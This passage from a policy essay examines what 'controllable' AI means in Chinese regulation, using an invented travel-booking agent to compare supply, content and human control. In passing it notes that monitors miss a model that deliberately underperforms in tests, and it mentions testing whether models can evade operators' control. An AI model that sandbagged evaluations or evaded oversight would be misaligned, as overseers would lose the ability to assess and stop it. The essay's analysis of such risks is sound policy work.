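None of this requires that people be able to stop an AI system. The regulation of agents comes closest. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that regulators have reused their registration and testing tools for labelling and companion chatbots, and mentions "emerging safeguards on agentic AI". These safeguards still seem to be emerging, since TC260's third framework, published two months later, gives detailed advice on agents but has no legal force. Wang (2026),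 in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, notes that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January and raised penalties for violations. Higher fines do not help, though, if the law contains no duty to keep a system stoppable.

The 2026 rules therefore weaken the claim that China regulates AI only to protect its censorship, but the table's entry for human control is still "no". Specific rules for machines such as self-driving cars are a separate matter.

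This could change quickly, because Chinese officials issue narrow regulations and reuse the tools of earlier ones, a method they call "small, fast, flexible" (*xiao, kuai, ling*). The work of the industry alliance behind the 2024 pledge has also been a useful predictor of binding rules. In 2019 and 2020, its working groups produced recommendations and an earlier pledge, which became a basis for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that took effect in 2022 and 2023. If the 2024 pledge followed the same timetable, binding rules would arrive between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say that Singer's prediction has failed.

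### An illustration with three systems

The following example is invented. A Chinese travel company wants to offer its customers an AI agent that answers questions and books trips. It considers three systems:

- A closed model that an American company runs on its own servers. The travel company can halt the agent at any moment, with a switch that the model cannot reach.
- A Chinese chatbot that has passed its security assessment and completed its filing with the CAC. Its developer runs it on servers in China.
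- The model behind that Chinese chatbot, which the travel company downloads as open weights, retrains on its own booking records and runs on its own computers.

| System | Supply control | Content control | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model | Fails, because the supplier or its government can cut it off | Fails, because it has no filing | Passes, as far as stopping it is concerned |
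| Filed Chinese chatbot | Passes, unless it depends on foreign chips | Passes | Unknown, because the filing did not test it |
| Downloaded and modified model | Passes, with the same exception | Unknown until someone tests it again | Good for this copy, if the company builds a working switch; poor for all copies together |

An official, a censor and an engineer could each call a different system the most "controllable". An official who cared only about suppliers would choose the third, since nobody can withdraw a file that the company already has. A censor would choose the second. An engineer worried about an agent making thousands of wrong bookings might prefer the first, because it is the only one with a switch that is known to work.

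The third system is the hardest to judge. Retraining can change a model's political answers, so the original filing is weak evidence of how the modified version will answer. But the changes may be smaller than the company expects. Colville tested Sunflower, which a Ugandan non-profit and the Ugandan government built from Alibaba's Qwen-3 for use in local languages. Some of the Chinese slant had apparently survived, and the model had acquired a Ugandan one. Asked in Luganda, it described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and avoided criticising the country's human rights record, although its answers about Taiwan's history were balanced. It also defended the high salaries of Uganda's members of parliament, which the original Qwen models freely describe as controversial.

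The travel company has human control over its own copy of the model because it can unplug its computers. The original developer can't shut down the copies that thousands of other people may have downloaded, and some of those people may have removed the safeguards. A rule requiring every operator to have a stop button would help with careful operators but not with criminals.

Two kinds of control can conflict if the American model's supplier, as well as its customer, has an off switch. An engineer would see the supplier's switch as a useful second way to stop a dangerous agent, but under GB/T 36630, a supplier's ability to shut down a customer's system is the danger that "controllable" products are meant to avoid.

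### Shared tools

The kinds of control are harder to separate in practice than in a table because they use many of the same tools. A company can search its agent's activity logs for forbidden phrases, data sent to a foreign supplier, or attempts to obtain passwords. The CAC can use a filing system to identify which company runs a service, whether the problem is a banned slogan or an agent that has attacked a bank. A developer that can return a model to an earlier version can undo either kind of failure.

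This makes it easier for China to add human control to its existing rules. The CAC could ask each company how quickly it can halt its agent, and demand a demonstration, without a new law or agency. It already has the forms, the inspectors and some experience working with developers.

The tools are weak evidence of purpose, so it is more useful to look at what inspectors monitor for. A keyword filter can catch a forbidden name but will not detect a model that deliberately performs badly in a test.

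### Which humans?

*Kekong* ("controllable") leaves open who should have control. "Human control" rules out machines but doesn't specify which people. Sheehan and Singer list among the party's fears that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Human control and party control may hardly differ for a party that claims to lead everything in China, but they can differ a great deal for everyone else.

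At least four parties could control the travel company's agent: the customers, the company, the developer and the state. Their wishes will often conflict. For example, a customer may want help planning a trip to a politically sensitive place, and the company may be glad to sell it, but the developer may block the request to avoid trouble with the CAC. The customer would then get no answer, even though the agent was under human control throughout.

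Wang thinks the Chinese state has settled the larger version of this question in its own favour. She quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang: "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for." Chinese founders rarely say in public what AI is for or what limits it should have.

The difficulty extends beyond China. The Strategist, an Australian policy website, points out that a common definition of AI safety leaves out protecting society from abuse by governments. A test of whether a model obeys its operator is useful whoever the operator is, and a model that passes will obey a secret policeman as readily as a doctor. This may make it easier for China and the United States to cooperate. Sheehan suggests that they share ways of testing whether a model can evade a human operator's control, which they could do without agreeing on who the operator should be.

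That question matters more for people on the receiving end of AI. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes an "AI justice pipeline" in China that runs from surveillance and policing through the courts to prisons. Officials can be in control at every stage while the defendant has no control at all. In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway. After Lao's more recent warnings about surveillance and a national digital identity system, the authorities deleted the posts and suspended the professor's social media account, according to Wang. A face scanner in a subway station is controllable in the technical sense, since its operators can adjust it or switch it off. Under the ethical norms of 2021, people should also have the right to refuse an AI service, but passengers cannot use that right if the only way to the platform is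 past the camera.
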